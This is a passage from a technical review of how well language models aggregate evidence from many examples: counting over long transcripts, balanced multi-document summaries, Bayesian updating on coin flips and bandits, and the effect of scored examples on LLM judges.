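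Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7% on single episodes and 54.1% on three episodes together. GPT-5 scored 58.7% and 36.5%. To check for memorised answers, Bertsch and colleagues gave three models 100 questions with the episode numbers but no transcripts. The best run got six right.

What counts as one event is often unclear in these transcripts. In one passage, a player makes a roll, undoes it after a discussion of the rules, and rolls again. The fans' records treat this as a single roll. Agent rollouts have similar ambiguities. An agent may call a tool with the wrong input, get an error, and repeat the call, and a model counting tool calls has to decide whether that was one action or two.

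The models' lack of knowledge about the game explains little of the difficulty. Adding a list of spell levels or roll types to the prompt raised GPT-5's score on single episodes by 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.6.

### Does a summary keep the balance of its sources?

A written summary usually contains no count to check, so researchers have to measure its balance indirectly. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, did this with film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, which publishes the share of critics who liked each film. They had models summarise each film's reviews, about 27 on average, and used a separate small model to rate how positive each summary was. If the summaries keep the balance of opinion in the reviews, these ratings should rise with the share of positive reviews.

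When DeYoung and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 to summarise the reviews, it summarised them one at a time instead of aggregating them. They got better results by showing it an example and asking for an "opinionated summary" in its own words.

With this prompt, GPT-4's summaries followed the critics closely, with an R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). The website's human-written summaries reached 0.70, and none of the other models exceeded 0.61. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because its summaries were about four times as long as the human ones, which left more room to describe a mixed reception.

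DeYoung and colleagues then varied the mix of reviews for films that had both positive and negative ones. They removed the positive reviews in steps of 10% until none were left, and did the same with the negative reviews. The tone of a faithful summary would change with the mix, but GPT-4's R² dropped to 0.46. In general, the models' summaries changed tone too little, and only after the mix had changed a lot.

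One possible reason, DeYoung and colleagues speculate, is that models had memorised the original summaries in training. That seems especially plausible for GPT-4, because the prompt named the film. The model could have written about the film's reputation instead of the supplied reviews, in which case the impressive first result partly measures memory. A fresh group of rollouts has no published reviews to memorise, but an aggregator might still rely on its expectations about how hard the task is.

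In a similar test, DeYoung and colleagues removed medical trials from each set so that the correct conclusion about a treatment changed from a significant effect to no significant effect, or the reverse. GPT-4's summaries conveyed the correct conclusion 53% of the time for the altered sets, compared with 64% for the original sets. This measurement is weak because the software used to classify the conclusions matched the underlying statistics only 69% of the time, even on summaries by human experts.

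Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, asked models for a verdict, which avoided the problem of interpreting prose. They took 284 conclusions from 100 expert reviews of medical evidence and gave 24 models the studies behind each one. Each model had to classify the outcome as higher, lower or no different under a treatment, or else classify the effect as uncertain or the data as insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the experts on 62.4% of questions.

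Accuracy rose with the share of studies that individually pointed to the right answer, and tended to fall as the input got longer. So the models did best where they needed to aggregate least. The measured share contains some error because DeepSeek V3 judged which studies agreed with the answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Rare views and rare failures

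A summary can get the overall balance right and still leave out something uncommon. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this by having 18 models summarise up to 1,000 written public opinions on questions such as tariff policy. An evaluator trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

People who thought most Americans disagreed with them got lower scores than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on a question about how AI changes people's lives. Opinions that software identified as unusual scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower, while a random split produced a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002. The effect is small but appears real, although the evaluator's scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48).

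A summary can reasonably give a minority view less space, in proportion to how often it appears, but this is a problem when the rare cases matter most. If an agent handles seven customers correctly and refunds the wrong person once, that one rollout may be the most important in the group. An evaluator needs both the proportion of failures and a description of the rare ones, and telling a model to be representative doesn't make clear that it should provide both.

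The quality of the summaries improved as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* treats this as the models' failure to use larger inputs, but 100 people may already have expressed most of the views there were.

Several proposed remedies determine how common each opinion is before a model writes the summary. In *REFER* (2025), one prompted model classifies these frequencies, a second writes a summary, a third compares the summary with the frequencies, and a fourth revises it. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) warns that smaller models may struggle to extract such frequencies reliably. The method in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) instead classifies the opinions and gives the summarising model a small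 subset with the same distribution, which shortens the input and reduced the overemphasis on majority views.

DeYoung and colleagues generate several summaries and keep the one whose tone best matches the balance of the reviews, or none if all are too far off. This raised the R² of PRIMERA, a model built for summarising several documents, from 0.61 to 0.75, but GPT-4's only from 0.808 to 0.814. Selecting the best summary requires an independent estimate of the balance, which is calculated from labelled reviews, so the model only has to write prose that fits it.

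### From short texts to rollouts

A typical group of eight rollouts is much smaller than Oolong's lists. With around 130 text messages in an 8,000-token prompt, the best models scored between 85% and 91%. If eight rollouts each end with a clearly marked reward, a current model will probably count the successes correctly, at least when the rollouts are short.

But eight long rollouts can fill more than half a million tokens, well beyond the length at which GPT-5.4 scored 0.48. It's unclear how much this matters, because Oolong's longer lists also contain more items. Eight rollouts should be manageable if the number of items lowers the scores, but may not be if the number of tokens does. The *Critical Role* results are some evidence that the number of tokens is the cause. Many models scored about the same on transcripts as on lists of the same length, even though far fewer lines in a transcript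 matter to the answer.

Rollouts without known outcomes are also much harder to classify than spam. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains 1,000 rollouts from agents that use tools, and both successful and failed rollouts mix correct and incorrect steps. Failed rollouts have a higher proportion of incorrect steps, but the proportion doesn't reliably predict the outcome. Qwen3-4B, the agent with the lowest success rate, had a relatively high share of correct steps. An aggregator that counts correct and incorrect steps could therefore rank agents wrongly. Oolong's finding that labels help only a little shouldn't apply to rollouts like these, because a known outcome replaces a difficult judgement.

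Another difference is that failures tend to be longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compares successful and failed rollouts of coding agents on two sets of software problems. Failed rollouts had 13% to 19% more steps for an agent called SWE-agent, and 31% to 83% more for another called OpenHands. If a group has five successes and three failures, and the failures are 83% longer, then failures make up 37.5% of the rollouts but 52% of the steps. An aggregator influenced by the amount of text about each outcome would underestimate this agent's success rate. None of the experiments above tests for this, since the items within each Oolong dataset are all short, and Bertsch and colleagues do not report any systematic link between length and label.

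Whether an aggregator can skip parts of its input depends on the question. Lee and colleagues gave their aggregator tools to look up final answers, search a rollout for keywords and read selected steps. On long medical answers, with GLM-4.7-Flash, this scored 28.0, far more than combining final answers or summaries. The task was to write a good answer, and a few useful passages can be enough for that. Counting dice rolls requires finding all of them, and when Bertsch and colleagues had GPT-5 search the *Critical Role* transcripts in up to five steps instead of reading them in full, its score fell by 16 points on one episode and 18 on two.

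## Do models weigh the examples as sound statistics would?

A model can correctly count five successes in eight rollouts and still misjudge how much that result shows about the agent. For evidence this simple, statistics gives an exact answer, so researchers can check a model's estimates against it. Most have used coin flips, which work like rollouts with outcomes of 1 and 0.

### What the estimate should be

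Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible success rates that expresses what someone believes before seeing any rollouts. The convenient choice here is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which acts like a memory of a earlier successes and b earlier failures. After k successes in n rollouts, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is

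$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

A Beta(2, 2) prior gives slightly more weight to success rates near one half. After five successes in eight rollouts, the posterior mean is (2 + 5)/(4 + 8) = 7/12, or 0.58, a little below the observed 0.625. The prior has less effect as data accumulate. After one success in one rollout, the posterior mean is 0.6, compared with an observed proportion of 1, while after 500 successes in 800 it is 0.624, almost the same as the observed 0.625.

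The right answer depends on the prior. Someone who knows that similar agents succeed about 80% of the time might use Beta(8, 2), and would get 0.72 from the same eight rollouts. A model that answers 0.7 may have made a mistake or may have a different prior. Researchers can get around this problem by giving the model so many examples that the prior hardly matters, stating the prior in the prompt, or checking whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

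### Order and consistency

One consistency check is to shuffle the examples. If the same policy produces eight independent rollouts, they are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same outcomes is equally probable:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(n)})$$

for any reordering σ. The posterior above depends only on k and n, so the order of the rollouts in the prompt shouldn't affect the estimate. This no longer holds if the agent learns between attempts, because later rollouts are then better evidence about what it can do now.

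Language models read text in sequence, and nothing in their design guarantees that order won't matter. There is a theoretical reason to expect something close, though. A model trained on text from many unknown sources predicts best if it infers the source from what it has read so far. For a series of outcomes, that would make its prediction

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,d\theta$$

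where θ is the unknown success rate. Many researchers have proposed that in-context learning approximates this calculation. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea through a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property.

In their test, a model reads, say, 50 coin flips and predicts the next one, then generates more flips and predicts again. Averaged over many generated continuations, the second prediction should match the first, because the model has received no new information. If the average drifts, the model is treating its own generated flips as evidence.

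Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 generated flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They also found that GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given few examples, which is a concern for anyone who has only eight rollouts.

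Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept these violations but argue that what matters is how much they cost. They measure how much worse a model's predictions score than exact Bayesian ones, and prove that the expected cost of using one random order has two parts:

- the cost of the average prediction over all orders
- a penalty, never negative, for using a single order instead of that average.

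After 256 outcomes of 0 or 1, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were 0.020 bits worse than the exact ones, and the 14B version's were 0.011 bits worse. The 7B model's probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. This error is small, but it's about the same as the average sampling error in 100 flips of a fair coin, so the model loses some of the benefit of having 256 examples.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as "Bayesian". For an evaluator, the loss in accuracy seems the more useful measure. The proof also suggests averaging the estimates from several shuffled prompts, which can be expected to do at least as well as using one, though it can't remove an error that all the orders share.

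Training can also reduce sensitivity to order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on 50 random orders of each context. Their predictions barely changed on a task where order was irrelevant, but did change on one where it mattered. Fine-tuning isn't an option for a training-free evaluator, but the result shows that the architecture can ignore order when it is irrelevant.

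### How far the estimate moves

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models by measuring the probability they gave to heads on the next coin flip. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling the base models how often the coin landed on heads had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Example flips had more influence than these descriptions, and just three helped a lot, but even 100 didn't bring Llama-3.1-8B all the way to the right probability.

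Gupta and colleagues attribute the models' errors to their priors and consider the updating broadly sound. But the updating in their data best fits a modified rule, in which each new flip multiplies the weight of everything before it by a factor γ. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1, while the fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, depending on the model. The flips' total weight can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), so even at γ = 0.91, a model behaves as if it had seen at most 11 flips.

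Applying the fitted values to eight rollouts, with five successes and a Beta(2, 2) prior, gives these estimates:

| Updating rule | Three failures come last | Three failures come first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (γ = 1) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (γ = 0.88) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (γ = 0.47) | 0.10 | 0.98 |

These values probably overstate the problem. In the experiment that produced them, the coin's probability of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through, and discounting old flips is sensible if that probability can change. The same models might weigh flips from a stable coin more evenly.

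*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used coins that stayed the same and showed 100 flips to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished better between coins with 25%, 50% and 75% heads. However, smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to the middle, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1.

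Some of this overshooting may come from the wording of the prompt, which is "Predict the next flip". If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best guess for every flip is heads. A model that answers with its best guess will therefore put nearly all its probability on heads, even if it has estimated the proportion correctly. An evaluator that uses the model's probability of "yes" in response to "Will this agent succeed?" could overshoot for the same reason.

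Samanta and colleagues also compared showing all the flips in one prompt with showing one per turn of a conversation. The format made a visible difference for the smaller models, though the evidence was identical.

A model might also jump between conclusions instead of moving gradually. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether a sequence of flips came from a random process. When the sequence repeated a short pattern, the model was at first highly confident that it was random, but after a certain number of flips it quickly became highly confident that it was not. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as model selection, where GPT-3.5 commits to the single most probable explanation instead of weighing several. An aggregator that worked this way might switch from calling an agent reliable to calling it unreliable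 after just one more failure.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because exact Bayesian updating is also abrupt here. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of that pattern against a fair coin, so eight such flips raise its probability from 6% to 94%.

When the same study had models generate coin flips, GPT-3.5's sequences contained too few long runs of heads or tails, much as people's do when they try to be random. If the same bias affects how a model reads examples, the model could overweight three failures in a row, but the study didn't test this.

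### Estimates with reasoning and code

In the coin-flip tests, the models answered without reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares models with and without reasoning, including some released in 2026. Its main test is set in an invented world with eight classes of protein. The prompt contains the prior, the exact rules linking each class to its test results, and the results of up to six experiments. The model must give the probability of each class.

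Without reasoning, all five models tested were far from the exact answer after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning on, the three models that support reasoning came close to the exact answer, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the program. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

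A harder version has no formula for the answer and requires a simulation. Models identified this without prompting, but when they couldn't run code, they sometimes made up its results. When Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

A current model should therefore have no trouble computing the posterior mean of 7/12 from a Beta(2, 2) prior and five successes in eight. But the protein test gives the model a rule for how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, which an evaluator of rollouts rarely has. When the customer-service agent modifies an order too early, the evaluator isn't told how much more likely this mistake is for an agent with a success rate of 0.6 than for one with a rate of 0.7.

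The second test, a game of 20 questions about animals, is closer to this situation. The model must judge for itself how well each answer fits each animal, and Filbry and colleagues check whether its overall beliefs agree with those judgements. Reasoning helped here as well, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. That only shows that the model combined its judgements properly, and the judgements could still be wrong.

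They also asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke a basic rule of probability more than half the time for most combinations of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. An evaluator that uses several prompts might therefore give an agent a 70% chance of success in one prompt and a 40% chance of failure in another, so small differences between values from separate prompts may mean very little.

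Models can also estimate quantities other than probabilities. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) gave models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by a new input, and found that their predictions rivalled those of linear regression and gradient boosting, two standard statistical methods. In a similar test by Chlon and colleagues, the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones rose from 0.935 with 25 pairs to 0.988 with 100. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a systematic error, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

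### Choosing actions from a history of rewards

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and otherwise 0. The agent has to estimate each arm's value from past rewards, but also explore by trying arms it is unsure about.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, mainly on a problem with five arms, where the best arm gives a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt contained the history either as a raw list of rounds or as a summary, calculated outside the model, of each arm's number of plays and average reward. Only one set-up worked on this problem: GPT-4 with the summary, a hint to explore, and an instruction (given twice) to reason step by step.

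Replacing the summary with the raw list made this set-up less reliable. Over 200 rounds, the share of runs in which GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half rose from 3% to 12%. This is weak evidence, because with 40 runs each, the increase is from about one run to five. The raw list also gave a slightly higher median reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues put more weight on the runs in which GPT-4 abandoned the best arm, because an agent that never returns to that arm can't discover its mistake.

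Their figures for how often the models chose the arm with the highest average so far show a much clearer effect of the summary:

| Model, with no hint and no step-by-step reasoning | Raw list | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, playing 100 rounds | 52% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5, one choice after 30 rounds | 34–50% | 82–94% |

(The ranges for GPT-3.5 cover histories produced in three different ways.) This fits the counting errors on long lists, although the prompts didn't ask for the arm with the highest average, and choosing another arm is sometimes good exploration. But GPT-4 with the summary and no other help explored too little. In six of ten runs, it never chose the best arm in the second half. Exploring too little matters less for an evaluator, since it only has to estimate the values and someone else can decide what to try next.

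*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tests exploitation separately by giving the model a history and asking only for the best action in a new situation. Models did this well on small problems but worse on moderately sized ones. Reasoning models outperformed the others, and summary statistics in the prompt again helped. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) identifies semantic priors, the expectations that come with the meaning of words, as another source of bias. A prompt that names the agent or describes it as experimental could bias an evaluator in this way.

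### Learning from attempts and their rewards

The results are more encouraging when a model has to produce a better attempt instead of an estimate. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) use a simple loop:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. The attempt receives one or more numerical rewards.
3. The model gets a new prompt with its earlier attempts and their rewards, along with an instruction to try something different or to aim for a higher reward.

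In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 makes the attempts and also, with a different prompt, scores each step by whether 24 is still within reach. In one example with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model calculates 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, and gets full marks for both steps. It then adds the remaining 4 instead of multiplying by it, which scores 0. The step scores show that only the last step needs to change, which a single 1 or 0 for the whole attempt would not.

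Song and colleagues compare this loop with independent attempts and with two methods in which the model writes itself advice, Self-Refine and Reflexion:

| Task | Rewards in the loop | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, solved at least once in 50 attempts | 90% | 49% (independent attempts) |
| ScienceWorld, simulated science experiments, best score out of 100 | 88 | 83 (Self-Refine) |
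| Guessing the abstract of a new paper from its title, share of wording recovered | 0.59 | 0.46 (Reflexion) |

In a fourth task, creative writing, an automatic judge preferred the loop's texts to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons and to the best of 50 independent attempts in 94%.

The abstracts control for memory because the papers appeared after the model's training data ended. Even the best of 1,024 independent attempts recovered only 0.44 of the wording. The loop continued to improve over 200 rounds, which suggests that the model learned something from the rewards. But the measure doesn't penalise extra words, so the model may have partly learned to write longer abstracts.

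Setting all the rewards to 0 made performance worse, as did limiting the prompt to the last three attempts. Song and colleagues show these results only as curves. The first comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of removing reward information, because a reward of 0 presents every attempt as a failure. Shuffling the real rewards among the attempts would have been a better control, because it would keep the same numbers but attach them to the wrong attempts.

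A study of Qwen3-32B's internal workings randomised the rewards, giving each text a 1 or a 10 by chance. In 29% of the attention heads examined (the parts of the network that determine which earlier text influences the next word), attention to a text depended on its reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The model therefore responds to the rewards themselves and not just to the quality of the texts, but this doesn't show that it weighs them correctly. To improve on its earlier attempts, a model may only need to identify which ones scored highest and build on those.

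### Direction and calibration

A calibrated evaluator's estimates match actual success rates, so about 70% of the agents it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. The experiments above support only the weaker claim that estimates generally rise after successes and fall after failures.

This can be enough to rank two actions with eight rollouts each, if the evaluator exaggerates both in the same way. When the groups differ in size, the ranking also depends on how far the estimates move. Suppose one action succeeded in its only rollout and another in seven out of eight. The first ranks higher by simple proportions, 1 to 0.875, but a Beta(2, 2) prior gives estimates of 0.60 and 0.75, which reverses the order.

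The order of examples can reverse a ranking even between groups of the same size. With the γ of 0.88 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, five successes followed by three failures give an estimate of 0.50, while four failures followed by four successes give 0.60 despite including one fewer success.

Calibration matters most when a decision depends on the estimate itself, for example if a company deploys an agent only once its estimated success rate passes 0.9. The evaluator then also needs to report its uncertainty, since eight rollouts and 800 can lead to nearly the same estimate. A prediction of the next flip is a single probability, so it can't show whether a model is more uncertain when it has fewer rollouts. A direct test would ask the evaluator for an estimate and a range, with different numbers of rollouts, and count how often the true success rate falls inside the range.

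## Do scored examples make a model a better judge of a single output?

A model that rates answers from 1 to 10 has to decide what counts as a 7. One way to help is to put earlier answers and their scores in the prompt before the new answer. The model must then infer a standard from the examples and apply it to that answer. Researchers call the prompt zero-shot if it has no examples, few-shot if it has a few, and many-shot if it has dozens or hundreds.

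### Examples with and without evaluations

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested two prompt designs in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o rated answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and gave a reason for each rating. When it rated the whole test set twice without examples, nearly half of the ratings changed the second time.

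One design shows the model a series of questions, each with an answer and a written evaluation, followed by the new question and answer. The other shows most of the examples without evaluations, then adds four with evaluations to demonstrate the format. The second design comes from work on problem solving, where a list of unsolved problems can help a model. It seems less promising for a judge, because an answer without a score doesn't show how answers should be scored.

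For the test, LLaMA-3-70B answered 200 of the problems. The examples were chosen at random from GSM8K's training set for each answer. GPT-4o had written the examples' evaluations itself, without seeing any other examples. Prompts contained up to 128 examples, and each larger prompt included all the examples from the smaller ones.

Agreement between repeated ratings rose with the number of evaluated examples, but adding unevaluated ones made almost no difference. Song and colleagues present these results as bar charts without numerical values, so it is hard to tell how large the gain was. They also mention that agreement stopped improving when they tried 256 and 512 examples.

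### Why agreement with oneself isn't accuracy

Song and colleagues argue that a judge's ratings don't need to be perfectly accurate, and that it may be enough for them to agree over repeated runs. But a judge that gives every answer an 8 agrees with itself perfectly. It helps to split a rating into three parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{deserved score} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Repeating a rating reveals only a judge's random error, not its consistent bias. If a judge overrates every wrong answer by three points, it does so both times and the two ratings match. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with a panel of human raters.

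Examples that the judge scored itself can also reinforce its bias. If GPT-4o tends to give an 8 to tidy solutions with the wrong final number, its 128 evaluations will include many such 8s, and a judge that learns from them will give 8s to wrong answers more consistently.

If most of GPT-4o's errors were noise, the examples could still have improved its accuracy, much as the mean of several ratings is more accurate than a single rating. Song and colleagues could have checked this, because every GSM8K problem has a known answer, but they don't report whether right answers got higher ratings than wrong ones.

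Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of written evaluations of the same answer, one produced with examples and one without. Because models often favour an option for its position, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders. In one order, the evaluations produced with examples won clearly. In the other, they did worse with few examples but improved as the number grew. They were still ahead when the two orders were combined. GPT-4o also tends to favour certain letters, so the researchers swapped the labels A and B as well, and the advantage remained.

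Swapping the two evaluations cancels out a preference for a position or a letter, but not for a style. GPT-4o was choosing between two of its own evaluations, one of which imitated many others by GPT-4o. The comparison criteria included depth, creativity and detail as well as accuracy, so GPT-4o could prefer the evaluation with the fuller explanation even if the rating was wrong.

### Scoring by the best-fitting mixture

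Si, Sridhar and Lee, in *In-Context Quality Scoring*, a preprint from 2025, use scored examples without asking the model for a score. They rely on the idea that a good output should look more probable after a prompt full of good outputs than after a prompt full of bad ones. The method works like this:

1. Collect a small pool of good and bad examples (fewer than 60 in their experiments).
2. Build several prompts from the pool, each with a different share $r$ of good examples, from 0 to 1.
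3. After each prompt, add the new question and measure how probable the model finds the output under evaluation.
4. Return the share $r$ whose prompt made the output most probable.

For a question $x$ and an output $y$, the score is therefore

$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_{r}\; \log P(y \mid \text{examples}_r,\, x)$$

Suppose each prompt contains eight examples, and the model gives these (invented) log-probabilities to a reply from the customer-service agent:

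| Good examples in the prompt | Share $r$ | Log-probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | −14.2 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −12.9 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | −12.1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | −11.6 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | −12.4 |

The reply scores 0.75. It is about 13 times as probable after the prompt with six good examples as after the prompt with none, but only about twice as probable as after the prompt with eight. A different choice of examples could easily make the reply most probable after the prompt with eight, which would change the score to 1. Si and colleagues therefore also test ICQS-Epistemic, which draws several sets of examples for each share of good examples, averages the log-probabilities, and then picks the share with the highest average.

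(The algorithm box in the preprint conflicts with this description. It picks the least probable prompt and makes $r$ the share of bad examples. These two reversals cancel out for a clearly good or bad output, but an output that fits best in the middle would get a score of 0 or 1.)

Si and colleagues justify the method by treating in-context learning as Bayesian inference, but that doesn't explain where the scores between 0 and 1 come from. If the model simply treated the examples as random draws from a good source and a bad one, the probability of an output would be

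$$P_r(y) = r\,P_{\text{good}}(y) + (1-r)\,P_{\text{bad}}(y)$$

This is a straight line in $r$, so its highest point is always at 0 or 1. Apart from noise, a single output can only score 0.75 if the model does something else with the mixture, such as treating it as one source of middling quality. Some models do seem to do this. When the examples were all clearly positive or negative financial news, the method gave unseen neutral sentences scores of 0.75 to 1. The theory doesn't guarantee that other models will do the same.

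### How it compares with a plain judge

The most detailed comparison uses LLaMA-2-7B to judge whether sentences from financial news have the right sentiment label. The plain judge is the same model without examples. In the "ordinary examples" condition, the model reads labelled sentences and predicts the label itself. The figures are accuracies:

| Case to judge | Plain judge | Ordinary examples | In-Context Quality Scoring |
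|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong label | 48.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Positive or negative sentence labelled neutral | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Neutral sentence | 46.7% | 0% | 67.7% |

The method beats the plain judge in three of the four cases and loses in the other. It does no better than ordinary examples on clearly right or wrong labels, so its advantage over them comes entirely from the labels in between. The plain judge is also a weak baseline, since it misjudged about half of the wrong labels. A current model would be much harder to beat.

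The other tasks contain less evidence about plain judges:

- **Film reviews.** Correct labels were most probable after prompts with only good examples, and wrong labels after prompts with only bad ones. Si and colleagues show this as curves, with no figures for the judge.
- **Ranking four small models on 30 financial questions.** The method recovered the right order. It also picked up that two models change places when a "neutral" answer earns partial credit.
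- **Ranking 57 models by their jokes.** The rank correlation with human preferences was 0.486, compared with 0.305 for ordinary examples.
- **ChaosNLI**, which records how people's opinions divide on whether one sentence follows from another. The mean error was 0.246, compared with 0.333 for ordinary examples. Averaging over several sets of examples reduced it slightly, to 0.240.

Si and colleagues report that their method outperformed both baselines overall, but they give no figures for the plain judge on the last two tasks. For each method, they tried several numbers of examples and reported the best result, which inflates all the scores. The joke ranking is also noisy, because 420 comparisons among 57 models include each model only about 15 times. The human ranking puts a version of GPT-4 next to the much weaker LLaMA-13B at one end of the list.

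### Do a few examples help?

On average, a few examples seem to make little difference to current judges. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of human ratings. A judge passes on a dataset if it can replace one of three human annotators without increasing the group's disagreement by more than 10%. Of 201 combinations, judges passed in 75 (37.3%) without examples and 71 (35.3%) with a few.

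The results varied by model. Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 65% of datasets without examples and 80% with them, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 41% to 29%. These are differences of three and two datasets, so they could be due to chance. The best approach overall was a majority vote over three prompts (one plain, one with examples and one asking for step-by-step reasoning), at 41.3%. Omar and colleagues also found that using more examples could help, but the trend depended on the dataset.

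*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) found much the same with older models. Its prompts contained an example of each possible verdict, chosen from cases where the human raters agreed. The examples barely improved the judges, with a few exceptions such as Claude 3 Sonnet, whose agreement with people on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%.

With a starting point of only 4.5%, the judge may have assessed fluency well enough but used the scale differently from the raters, which examples are well suited to correcting. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this from three open models that scored health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Without examples, the models' scores had about a third of the spread of human scores, and with examples about 60%. The correlation with human scores rose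 only from 0.08 to 0.12. So the examples got the models to use more of the scale but barely helped them identify which answers people preferred.

### Choosing the examples

In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), Llama models scored answers from admissions interviews. On one question, three scored examples (one low, one medium and one high) raised agreement with human scores from 0.215 to 0.363, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower with four or five examples, because the models' scores drifted towards the last example's score. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect with coin flips, where recent flips counted for more than earlier ones.

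Examples from only one end of the scale also did worse than a balanced set. High-scoring examples reinforced the models' tendency to overrate, and low-scoring ones didn't show them what a top answer looked like. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) extends this balancing to ratings with several dimensions by grouping stories with similar human scores and choosing representative examples from the groups.

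Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured the effect of balance more directly. LLaMA-3.1-8B had to accept or reject answers to questions about videos, after four examples with verdicts. The answers stayed the same and only the examples changed. This is how often the judge accepted an answer, compared with people:

| Dataset | 1 of 4 examples accepted | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | People |
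|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 58.0% | 55.0–55.5% | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 64.0% | 61.5–66.0% | 83.0% | 63.5% |

Giving the judge mostly accepted examples made it far too lenient, but giving it mostly rejected ones didn't make it too strict. On NExT-QA, the lenient judge accepted 66 answers that people had rejected, and rejected only 7 that people had accepted. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge is already biased towards acceptance, so accepted examples add to the bias while rejected ones must first offset it. The evidence comes from one small judge and one set of mostly accepted examples, which also had a different mix of question types. The finding still matters in practice because people often pick good outputs as examples.

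In-Context Quality Scoring depends on a similar sensitivity to the mix of examples. If a model's probabilities also barely changed until the mix was even and then jumped, the shares of each kind of example would make a very uneven scale.

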